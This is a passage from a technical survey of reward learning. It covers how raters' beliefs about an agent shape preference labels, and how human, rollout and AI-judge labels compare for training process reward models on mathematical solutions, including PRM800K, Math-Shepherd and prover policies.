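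In the safe-or-risky task, let γ be 0.9, so the reward for the follow-up choice is multiplied by 0.9. The best trained agent takes the risky action, follows up correctly and earns 0.9. A belief that the agent succeeds 51% of the time yields the same labels as a belief in a perfect agent, so it also counts as ideal, although under it the risky action is worth only 0.018. A rater who puts the chance of success at 49% values the risky action at −0.018 and prefers the safe one, and the agent trained on these labels earns 0. The two beliefs differ by 0.036 on the risky action, and dividing by 0.1 gives a bound of 0.36, which is less than the actual loss of 0.9.

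An older bound by Singh and Yee, quoted in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), avoids this difficulty by measuring every error against Q\*. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2/(1−γ) times the largest error. The factor of 2 appears because the estimates can undervalue the better action and overvalue the worse one at the same time.

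Dandekar and colleagues could close the gap by requiring the ideal belief to match the values of π_best. For a tabular agent with enough noiseless comparisons, this adds no difficulty, because π_best is then optimal and the ideal belief is that the agent will play perfectly. But the theory is most interesting for agents that cannot learn to follow all the labels. For them, the requirement may be impossible to meet, because they may be unable to learn the action with the highest value under π_best without getting worse in other states.

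The performance difference lemma also supports a more modest argument for realistic beliefs. Suppose the rater imagines the agent exactly as it is now, and training teaches it the preferred action in some states while leaving its behaviour in the others unchanged. In the states where it learned, its new actions have advantages of at least zero under the old policy. In the rest, its advantages average zero. The lemma then implies that the trained agent is at least as good as the old one, even though it learned only some of the preferred actions. Labels based on perfect play don't guarantee this, because the agent may learn to take the cliff road without learning to steer along it.

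### Assumed noise and real noise in a gridworld

To measure how much a rater's wrong belief about an agent affects the agent's score, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on simulated labels in a seven-by-seven gridworld. They independently varied the noise in the agent's behaviour and the noise that the simulated rater assumed. A rater who assumes no noise believes the agent acts perfectly. If realistic beliefs were always best, each agent would score highest when the rater assumed its true noise level.

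The results do not always follow that pattern. For an agent with noise of 0.1, the belief in a perfect agent still did best, scoring 3.11 against 1.47 for the accurate belief. At a noise of 0.3, the difference between the two was small. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that assuming an optimal agent is often the wrong choice for raters. The qualifier "often" matters because the evidence for this conclusion comes from agents with noise above 0.3.

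The benefit of correcting a rater's belief about the agent should depend partly on the noise level. Suppose a short path runs through three squares next to a pit, a detour takes four extra moves, and falling into the pit is as bad as 50 extra moves. When noise strikes, the agent moves in one of four directions at random. With a noise of 0.1, it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the three squares, or about 7% in all. The expected penalty is 3.7 moves, so the short path is slightly better than the detour. The short path is also better for a perfect agent. With a noise of 0.3, the chance of falling rises to about 21% and the expected penalty to 10.4 moves, so the detour is much better. Below the break-even noise level, a rater who believes the agent is perfect already prefers the right path, so correcting that belief gains nothing.

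This explains why an accurate belief might bring no benefit at low noise, but not why it should do so much worse. The training method offers one possible reason. Dandekar and colleagues used the algorithm from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which, like SP3O, learns a policy directly from comparisons. It works in a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. There, an action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which the optimal policy takes it:

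$$A^{*}(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^{*}(a \mid s)$$

The constant α sets the weight given to variety. The algorithm can replace the unknown advantages with the probabilities of the policy it is training, and adjust these until they explain the labels. This assumes that the rater expected perfect play. Labels from a rater who expects a noisy agent break that assumption, so in this experiment an accurate belief about the agent improves the results only if its benefit outweighs the harm from the mismatch. An algorithm that allowed for the rater's belief might produce a different pattern.

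### Safe and unsafe driving in CARLA

The gridworld experiment shows how raters' beliefs affect a trained agent, but its raters were simulated. To test whether people's beliefs affect their labels, Dandekar and colleagues ran a study with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One group of participants first watched a video of safe driving, another watched unsafe driving, and a third watched neither. Participants then gave their preferences on 15 pairs of clips. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146, and analysed 46 per group.

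The belief-based model predicts that people who expect bad driving will be less willing to prefer a clip that leaves the car in a position only a good driver could handle. The preferences of the two groups that watched a video differed (p = 0.015). If that p-value is not already corrected for the three possible comparisons between groups, it still falls just below the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that a standard correction would set. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the group with generally higher scores will have the higher score about 66% of the time, assuming no ties. The video shifted people's answers, but the two groups still overlapped a great deal.

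Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell whether raters expect good driving, bad driving or something in between when nobody briefs them. The study was too small to settle this. If the no-video group lay exactly halfway between the other two, a comparison with 46 people on each side would detect its difference from either one only about one time in four.

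This design comes closer than the dog experiment to testing what people expect an agent to do next. MacGlashan and colleagues also told participants beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" and showed them examples. But those participants rated one move at a time, so their ratings also depended on the standard they held the dog to. When raters choose between two clips that start from the same state, they apply the same standard to both, so it cancels out and their choice depends on what they expect the agent to do next.

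However, a video of bad driving can also remind people how terrible crashes are, and they may then put more weight on safety whoever is driving. That would be a change in what they want rather than in what they believe about this car. To test for this, a control group could watch the same accidents and learn that a different car caused them. If their preferences shifted just as much, the belief-based model would not explain the shift.

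Dandekar and colleagues analyzed only the answers that people gave with high confidence, which raises a further doubt. The restriction is reasonable in one respect, because people who are unsure may answer almost at random, and random answers hide a real effect. However, people stated their confidence after watching the video, and the video could have changed it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that selecting data by anything the treatment could have influenced can distort the estimated effect.

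Filtering by confidence can create a difference between groups that chose identically. Suppose people pick the riskier clip half the time, whichever video they saw. After the unsafe video, they are highly confident in 80% of their cautious choices and 50% of their risky ones. After the safe video, they are highly confident in 50% of their cautious choices and 80% of their risky ones. Among the highly confident answers, the riskier clip then makes up 38% of choices after the unsafe video and 62% after the safe one.

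Even then, the video would have changed how confident people were. In the belief-based model, a larger gap between the two clips' scores should make a rater surer as well as more consistent, so a shift in confidence is weak evidence for the model. Whether choices also shifted matters more to a developer who trains on every label, confident or not, because in this example both groups would give the same labels. Analysing all the answers would show whether the effect survives, as would combining choice and confidence on a single scale, from "surely the first clip" to "surely the second".

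The exclusion of 113 people, or 44% of those recruited, also calls for caution. Excluding inattentive participants doesn't bias the comparison if researchers identify them before showing the video. But if researchers identify them by their answers afterwards, and one video made people more likely to fail the attention check, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Overall, the study makes it likely that beliefs about an agent influence preferences, but it doesn't show that the 0.31 figure would hold for other raters or tasks.

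### Briefing raters about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to show raters representative runs of the agent before asking for preferences. This doesn't require a true reward function, and it is less demanding for raters than the training Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, which taught people to calculate regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that teaching raters to judge regret by intuition might work better than having them compute it. Watching an agent drive is a natural way to build that intuition, but neither study compared the two approaches.

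Raters who watch only a few runs can easily miss rare failures. If an agent crashes in 5% of its runs, a rater who watches ten of them has a 60% chance of seeing no crash. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Developers can save raters' time by showing fewer runs and stating the failure rate. The runs should also come from situations like those in the clips. A car that almost never crashes on wide roads may crash often beside a cliff, and a failure rate averaged over both would mislead a rater who has to judge the cliff road. Showing only the agent's best runs would affect raters as the safe video did in the study, even if the developer didn't intend it.

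Briefing raters can change their ratings in unintended ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated differently when they believed a system would learn from their ratings, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. A rater who sees that an agent is weak and knows that the ratings will train it may reward a clumsy attempt as encouragement, as people do with children and dogs. Developers should therefore tell raters whether to rate the step itself or to choose ratings that would teach the agent.

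Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating raters from manipulating them. Calibration brings raters' beliefs closer to what the agent can do, while manipulation gives them a false picture to obtain the labels someone wants. The distinction is clear enough when the developer wants an accurate forecast. It is harder to apply to the ideal belief, which is defined by the policy it leads to and may be false of the agent at the time of rating. If the agent will soon learn to handle the cliff road, the most useful labels may come from raters who think it already can. Showing raters doctored footage to convince them of this would be manipulation. The developer can get the same labels honestly by showing the agent's real runs and asking raters to assume, for the comparison, that it will drive the rest of the road well. Raters then know they are making an assumption, and the developer can record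 it with the labels and change it later.

Alternatively, the developer can leave raters' beliefs unchanged and have a program estimate them, as Marklund and Van Roy do. But their guarantee may not hold when labels are pooled from raters who imagine different policies. If some raters expect safe driving and others expect crashes, the program would have to estimate a separate forecast for each group. A crash that permanently destroys the car also violates the condition that the imagined long-run behaviour must not depend on where the clip ended.

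## Labelling the steps of mathematical solutions by hand and by rollout

Much of the research on step-level evaluation uses written solutions to mathematical problems, with each line or paragraph counting as a step. Raters seem not to need to forecast what the solver will do next, because a false equation stays false whoever writes the next line. Developers use the raters' labels to train a process reward model, which scores every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished result.

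Researchers can label the steps of a mathematical solution by asking people whether each step is correct. They can also have a language model continue from a step several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This second method estimates how likely the model is to succeed from that step, not whether the step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for models trained on either kind of label. The shared name makes results easy to misread.

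### PRM800K: people mark each step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known hand-labelling project, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, labels each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The researchers showed labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

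At first, labellers judged several possible next steps at a time, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Many of these solutions got stuck in long series of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made almost no progress. For the remaining 95% of the labels, the researchers generated complete solutions in advance and ended each task at the first negative step. This saves work, and labellers don't have to judge steps that build on a mistake. If a solver wrongly finds that *x* is 2 instead of 3 and then doubles it to get 4, labellers can reasonably disagree about whether the doubling is correct.

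Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward model by having each pick the best of many finished solutions to the same problem. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. With 1,860 candidates per problem, it picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

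The two models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. They used their large process model instead of human labellers to label the same solutions in different ways, and trained smaller models on those labels. Labelling each step worked better than giving the whole solution a single label at every amount of data, even when the large model supplied both kinds of label. Knowing where a solution goes wrong therefore helps apart from any benefit of catching right answers that rest on bad reasoning.

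In all these tests, the reward model chose among finished solutions, so nobody had to guess how the solver would continue, and correctness labels fit this use well.

### What a correctness label assumes about later steps

The labelling instructions for PRM800K do require a forecast in one place. Raters must judge whether a step makes progress, which depends on what could follow it. Applying a trigonometric identity, for example, is a detour unless the solver sees the next substitution. This judgement hardly mattered in the tests on finished solutions, where counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive changed the score from 78.2% to 77.4%. It did matter early in the project, when labellers were steering unfinished solutions. A rater who assumes a perfect solver can approve harmless detours forever, because such a solver can always start making progress on the next step.

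Even the validity of a step can depend on what comes later. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) includes a model's attempt to solve *x* = √(11 − 2*x*) + 4. The model moves the 4 to the other side and squares both sides. Squaring is legitimate but can introduce false solutions, in this case *x* = 1, so the solver has to check the candidates in the original equation. A rater who accepts the squaring step trusts that this check will follow. The model skipped it and gave 5 and 1 as the answer.

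Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that experts also struggle to judge a step without knowing the way to the answer. They hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by twelve language models. The annotators did not have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. They still discarded about 30% of the solutions, almost all because the annotators could not agree. The remaining 3,400 make up the ProcessBench test, in which a model must find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none.

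Li and Li prove that correctness labels equal action values when the solver who continues the solution never makes a mistake after a correct prefix and never recovers after a wrong one. They call this an idealised optimal policy, but a perfect solver who took over a wrong step would cross it out and start again. Given enough room to write, it would reach the right answer from any prefix, so correct and wrong steps would have the same value under the optimal continuation.

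Real models make mistakes and revise their work. Li and Li had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, continue 32 times from each step of 256 solutions. It generally reached the right answer more than 50% of the time after correct steps and less than 15% of the time after wrong ones. Success rates therefore help distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, but they are far from 100% and 0%.

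### Math-Shepherd: a model finishes the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with rollouts. They define a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they give a language model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer writes *N* continuations, and a program compares the final answer *a<sub>j</sub>* of each with the known answer *a*\*. The results give either a soft or a hard label:

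$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^{*}] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if at least one } a_j = a^{*}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The soft label estimates a step's action value when the completer writes the rest of the solution, so it reflects how well the step turns out on average. The hard label requires only one successful continuation, which is closer to the case of a developer who can retry a follow-up choice several times and keep the best result. Wang and colleagues used hard labels, with eight continuations per step, to build a training set of about 440,000 solutions.

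A problem from Lightman and colleagues shows how the count works. In a class of 30 students, 20 scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100, so the average is 84. One solution correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 but then wrongly rewrites it as 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100, which gives an average of 83.33. Suppose a completer continues eight times from each step, and two of the continuations from the wrong step correct the mistake.

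| Step | Right answers in 8 runs | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the total correctly | 8 | 1.00 | 1 | Correct |
| Rewrites it wrongly | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | Wrong |
| Adds it up to 2,500 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | None, as labelling has stopped |

The hard labels place the first error one step too late, because the completer sometimes repaired it.

The opposite error, labelling a good step as wrong, occurs when the completer is too weak to finish the solution. GPT-4 found the answer to another of the problems, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, in only 0.1% of its attempts. One of its successful solutions begins with the observation that 100° is not a special angle, so trigonometric identities will be needed. This step is true and sensible, but it barely improves the odds of reaching the answer. If a completer succeeds 0.1% of the time from there, there is a 99.2%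 chance that all eight runs will fail and the step will be labelled wrong.

A completer can also reach the right answer through luck or further mistakes. In the attempt that Li and Li describe, the model loses a minus sign while rearranging the equation, then factorises the result incorrectly, and the two mistakes cancel out. If it had then tested its candidate answers, it would have given the right one, 5. Solutions with wrong steps but right final answers are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions with right final answers and found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for the harder OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems.

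### Why more rollouts do not remove the error

If a single continuation succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of a positive hard label is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>, a formula that *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses to study noise in such labels. The same formula gives the chance that a hard label disagrees with a step's correctness:

| Step | *N* = 4 | *N* = 8 | *N* = 32 |
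|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the completer succeeds only 10% of the time | 66% | 43% | 3% |
| Correct, and the completer succeeds 50% of the time | 6% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| Wrong, but the completer still succeeds 5% of the time | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| Wrong, but the completer still succeeds 15% of the time | 48% | 73% | 99% |

Additional runs make correct steps on hard problems more likely to get positive labels, but they do the same for wrong steps. Wang and colleagues compared rollout labels with their own labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four runs per step, the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time, give or take about five points for a sample of this size. With more runs, the labels matched less often, which they attributed to wrong steps getting positive labels.

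More runs make soft labels more accurate only as estimates of *r*. A correct step on a hard problem may lead to success 5% of the time, and a wrong step on an easy problem 15% of the time. No cutoff on *r* can then classify both steps correctly, regardless of the number of runs. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* recommends putting less trust in positive labels that rest on only a few successes. This removes many repaired errors, but also correct steps on hard problems.

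Rollout labels worked well for getting right answers in the original experiments. Wang and colleagues used them to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model, with a reward after every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model raised it only to 81.8% and 31.3%. Their process reward model was also better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among finished solutions to MATH problems. They attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which wrote differently from the models under test.

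### Rollouts, an AI judge and people compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same small model on labels from different sources. They labelled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, once using rollouts and once by having the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and mark its steps. They also used the public Math-Shepherd data and PRM800K.

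They tested the trained models in two ways. The first, ProcessBench, uses an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0. In the second, the best-of-8 test, the model picks one of eight finished solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best-of-8 accuracy |
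|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, although there were far fewer of them, but the difference depended strongly on how hard the problems were. On grade-school problems, which completers can usually finish, the new rollout labels produced the best model. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, that model located only 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted 86.3%. We would expect a model to reject this many correct solutions if it had learned from a completer's failures on hard problems.

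In the best-of-8 test, the labels from people, the judge and new rollouts rank in the reverse order. But their scores differ by only one point, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%, so the test gives little reason to prefer any of the labels. The test also counts a right answer as a success even if the reasoning is wrong. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. Averaged over its four parts, the model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, and the model trained on PRM800K did so in 38.2%.

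Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one works for models trained on correctness labels, but using only the last step's score works better for models trained on rollouts. Suppose the estimated chances of success after the four steps of a correct solution are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Their product is 0.24, although the solution is finished and correct. Each estimate already accounts for the later steps, so multiplying the estimates counts those steps repeatedly, much as adding up advantages as if they were rewards does.

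To improve the training data, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. The model trained on these solutions was much better at finding errors than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as the one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger filtered dataset, their final models scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. The higher-scoring model had 72 billion parameters.

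Two further results fit the view that success rates are a poor measure of correctness. After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. In a test on unfiltered data, models did best when a step counted as correct if any of its eight runs succeeded, and did worse under stricter rules. Many correct steps on hard problems have low success rates, so both soft labels and strict cutoffs penalise them.

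The filter tends to remove solutions in which a step's correctness doesn't match its chance of leading to the right answer, such as a valid start on a problem that the completer cannot solve. It also keeps any labelling mistake that both methods make. Even so, the smaller of the final models located 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

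### Errors near the start of a solution

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. On problems that the completer rarely solves, it tends to fail even after correct steps, so the rollout labels place the first error too early. On problems it usually solves, the labels are more accurate. When they are wrong, they mostly place the first error slightly too late, because the completer can still repair the first mistake but not the later ones.

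Rollout labels are least reliable for early steps. After a correct early step, the model still has most of the solution in which to make a mistake, and after a wrong one, it has the most chances to correct itself. Li and Li accordingly found that success rates rose as correct steps accumulated. Developers often need reliable labels most for early steps, because a large proportion of the first errors in ProcessBench occur within the first few steps.

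Ding and colleagues adjust for the completer's ability by dividing its success rate after a step by its success rate from the start of the problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch but only 30% of the time after a certain step, the step's score is 0.75. This resembles an advantage expressed as a ratio, since it measures whether the completer is less likely to succeed after the prefix than from scratch. They use the adjusted scores only near the first error, as estimated from the rollouts, and keep hard labels elsewhere.

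Ding and colleagues' best model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They present this as a rise from 19.9, but that is the score the original language model got when it was simply asked to find errors, so the difference does not measure the benefit of cleaning the labels. Their model also flags errors more often than the PRM800K model. On Omni-MATH, it located 37.8% of the errors, against 29.8% for the PRM800K model, but it accepted only 53.1% of the correct solutions, against 86.3%.

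*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked rollout labels against the human labels in PRM800K. Across seven completers, the two sets of labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of the steps, and a completer with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 1.5 billion. Wang and colleagues reported 86% agreement, but on steps from grade-school problems. PRM800K consists mostly of wrong solutions that its creators selected because they looked convincing. A developer can also choose a different policy for the rollouts, which changes what the labels measure.

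Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under review. If it does, it no longer counts as a success for that step. In the class-average example, this would exclude both successes after the wrong rewriting, and the step would correctly get a hard label of 0. The filtering raised agreement with the human labels for every completer, to as much as 71%. Training on the corrected labels instead of the original rollout labels raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. Further rounds of training, in which the model replaced labels that differed strongly from its own predictions, raised the score to 57.4.

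This correction brings the labels closer to those for a solver who cannot revise. It does not improve the labels of correct steps from which the completer fails to finish the solution, because a failed continuation doesn't show which step caused the failure. It also makes the labels worse forecasts for an agent that will notice and repair its mistakes.

A wrong score near the start does the most damage when the scores guide a search. Beam search, for example, repeatedly extends the few highest-scoring prefixes and discards the rest. If a wrong early step gets a high score, the search may discard the sound alternatives and spend all its effort extending the solution from that step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing models accept too many wrong steps, partly because their training data contains mostly correct ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct,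 although only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly.

Better correctness labels would solve only part of this problem, because a search should also avoid valid routes that the model cannot complete. Soft rollout labels identify these routes, provided the completer is about as capable as the model that will carry out the search.

### Checking proofs in 2026

Rollout labels require a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. A program can't tell whether a continuation of a proof succeeded without checking the whole proof, and that is the task the labels are meant to help with. So as researchers have moved from competition problems with final answers to proofs, they have relied more on models that judge the reasoning directly.

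General language models were already good at judging solution steps in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without any special training for the task, well above the 78.3 of the best process reward model from Zhang and colleagues. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on human-graded competition proofs. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models, but up to about 25% less consistent. With better prompts, some of them matched the frontier models, so a developer may not need the most expensive model to label steps.

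Process reward models still depend on good step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly at locating errors on ProcessBench. The model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on their large filtered dataset did best.

The evidence on research-level proofs comes from small samples. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 proofs that experts had classified as valid or invalid. A language model that judged each proof as a whole caught the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. The paper proposes instead an agent that works through each deduction separately and accepts it only after deriving it in full.

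*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) sets a stricter standard, using 16 proofs that expert referees had reviewed, 13 of them flawed. A model gets credit only if it gives the right reason for an error, whereas on ProcessBench it can get credit for pointing to the right step for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) found that frontier models still missed critical errors in advanced proofs. It also found that models' skill at writing proofs did not consistently match their skill at checking them, so developers should choose a judge by testing how well it checks proofs rather than how well it writes them.

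*FaithSieve* (2026) uses formal verification, in which a program checks statements written in a precise logical language, as evidence for locating the first wrong step. If the translation into that language is faithful, the program can establish whether a step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of who writes the rest of the proof. This check isn't enough to decide whether to stop a prover that has written two hundred valid lines about a lemma it may never need. That decision requires an estimate of how often that prover finishes from such a position. Rollouts can provide this estimate if the prover writes in the formal language, because a program can then check each finished proof without a known answer.

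## Choosing the policy that finishes the solution

A developer who labels steps by rollout, as in Math-Shepherd, has to pick a model to finish the solutions. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue for using a model other than the one in training, which would be the obvious choice because the developer wants to raise its success rate. They call this other model the prover policy. They score each step by its advantage under the prover, which is how much the step changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. They also train a model, called a process advantage verifier, to predict this score.

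Automatically labelled step rewards had previously improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over rewards for the final answer, which was a practical reason to look for a new kind of score.

### Scoring a step by the change it makes

Setlur and colleagues first explain why they prefer the change in success rate to the success rate itself. In their example, a beam search can keep two prefixes and must choose among six next steps. Three extend a prefix from which the model succeeds 60% of the time, and three extend one from which it succeeds 30% of the time.

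| Step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| A3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| B2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

A search that ranks steps by action value keeps A1 and A2. It keeps A2, which lost 0.05, because its prefix was good, and drops B1, which gained 0.20. A search that ranks steps by advantage keeps B1 and A1.

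The first search may still be right. If the model now wrote one solution from each prefix, and the attempts were independent, A1 and A2 would produce at least one right answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 85% for A1 and B1. The argument for keeping B1 is that the search continues. A1 and A2 share every step but the last, so a flaw in the shared steps would harm both, while B1 preserves a different approach.

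Setlur and colleagues therefore combine the two measures. If π is the model in training and μ the prover, a step's score is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The weight given to progress is α. If the prover's advantages matched the changes in the table, B1 would replace A2 once α exceeded 0.2. Setlur and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their searches with two smaller models and 0.2 with the largest.

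### Too strong, too weak and too similar

Using the model's own advantage in this formula adds nothing to outcome training. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, raise the probability of an action in proportion to its score. Subtracting the same number from the score of every action in a state leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to one. The advantage A^π is Q^π minus V^π, which is the same for every action in a state, so A^π and Q^π produce the same average update. With μ = π, the formula therefore gives (1 + α) times the average update from Q^π alone, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

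A very strong prover is a poor choice for another reason. Setlur and colleagues illustrate it with the equations 4*x* + 3*y* = 25 and 7*x* + 6*y* = 49. The model might subtract the second equation from twice the first, which is a good step, or wrongly conclude that 10*x* + 9*y* = 25. A strong prover that takes over after the mistake discards it, starts again and finds *x* = 1, *y* = 7. It succeeds after either step and would have succeeded without them, so both steps score zero. A weaker prover builds on the false equation and gets a wrong answer, so the two steps get different scores. A very weak prover fails after both, so they score zero again.

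Suppose a solution takes ten choices between two options, any wrong choice ruins it, and the model chooses at random. The model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. Its success rate is 1 in 512 after a right first choice and zero after a wrong one. Even after a right first choice, there is an 82% chance that a hundred rollouts all fail, so the model's own rollouts rarely reveal the difference. A prover that gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds 39% of the time after a right first choice and never after a wrong one. A handful of its rollouts is usually enough to tell the choices apart.

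One way to get a somewhat stronger prover is to let the model try *K* times and keep a right answer if there is one. The success rate of this best-of-*K* policy follows the same formula as the chance of a positive hard label. The best *K* depends on the difficulty of the problem, as the gap between a good and a bad step shows:

| Prover | Hard problem (5% after the good step, 1% after the bad one) | Easier problem (50% and 20%) |
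|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 4 points | 30 points |
| Best of 4 | 15 points | 35 points |
| Best of 32 | 53 points | Under 0.1 points |

Setlur and colleagues also try to characterise good provers with a theorem. They show that a small update improves the model by an amount at least proportional to the sum of two quantities. One is the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps the model takes, which measures how well the prover distinguishes those steps. The other is the average product of the prover's and the model's advantages, which measures how far the two agree.

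The published proof does not establish this, because a difference between two averages changes sign from one line to the next. If we calculate the effect of a small update directly, the improvement is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(A^{\pi})^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\right]$$

averaged over the states the model visits. The prover contributes only through the second term, so distinguishing steps sharply brings no immediate gain unless its verdicts also agree with the model's own prospects. In the ten-choice task, the immediate gain is tiny however clear the prover's signal is, since learning the first choice only raises the success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. But every further choice learned doubles it again, and after eight or nine the model succeeds often enough to learn from outcomes alone. A prover's main benefit is probably this change in which prefixes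 the model reaches, which a bound on a single update can't capture.

A toy experiment by Setlur and colleagues fits this explanation. A small network had to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence and got a reward only if the whole sequence appeared. When trained on the advantages computed under a suitable prover, it reached full accuracy in under 1,000 iterations, while training on outcomes alone needed more than 10,000. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. The experiment used exact values, so it doesn't include the errors a learned verifier would make.

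### Search and training with Gemma 2

The main experiments used Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the MATH problems, then trained verifiers on more than 300,000 prefixes per model, with about 20 rollouts for each prefix.

In beam search with a best-of-4 prover, the combined score was 8 to 10 points more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions. It reached the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation. For the 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every beam size. When the three models served as provers for each other, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the largest model than that model was for itself.

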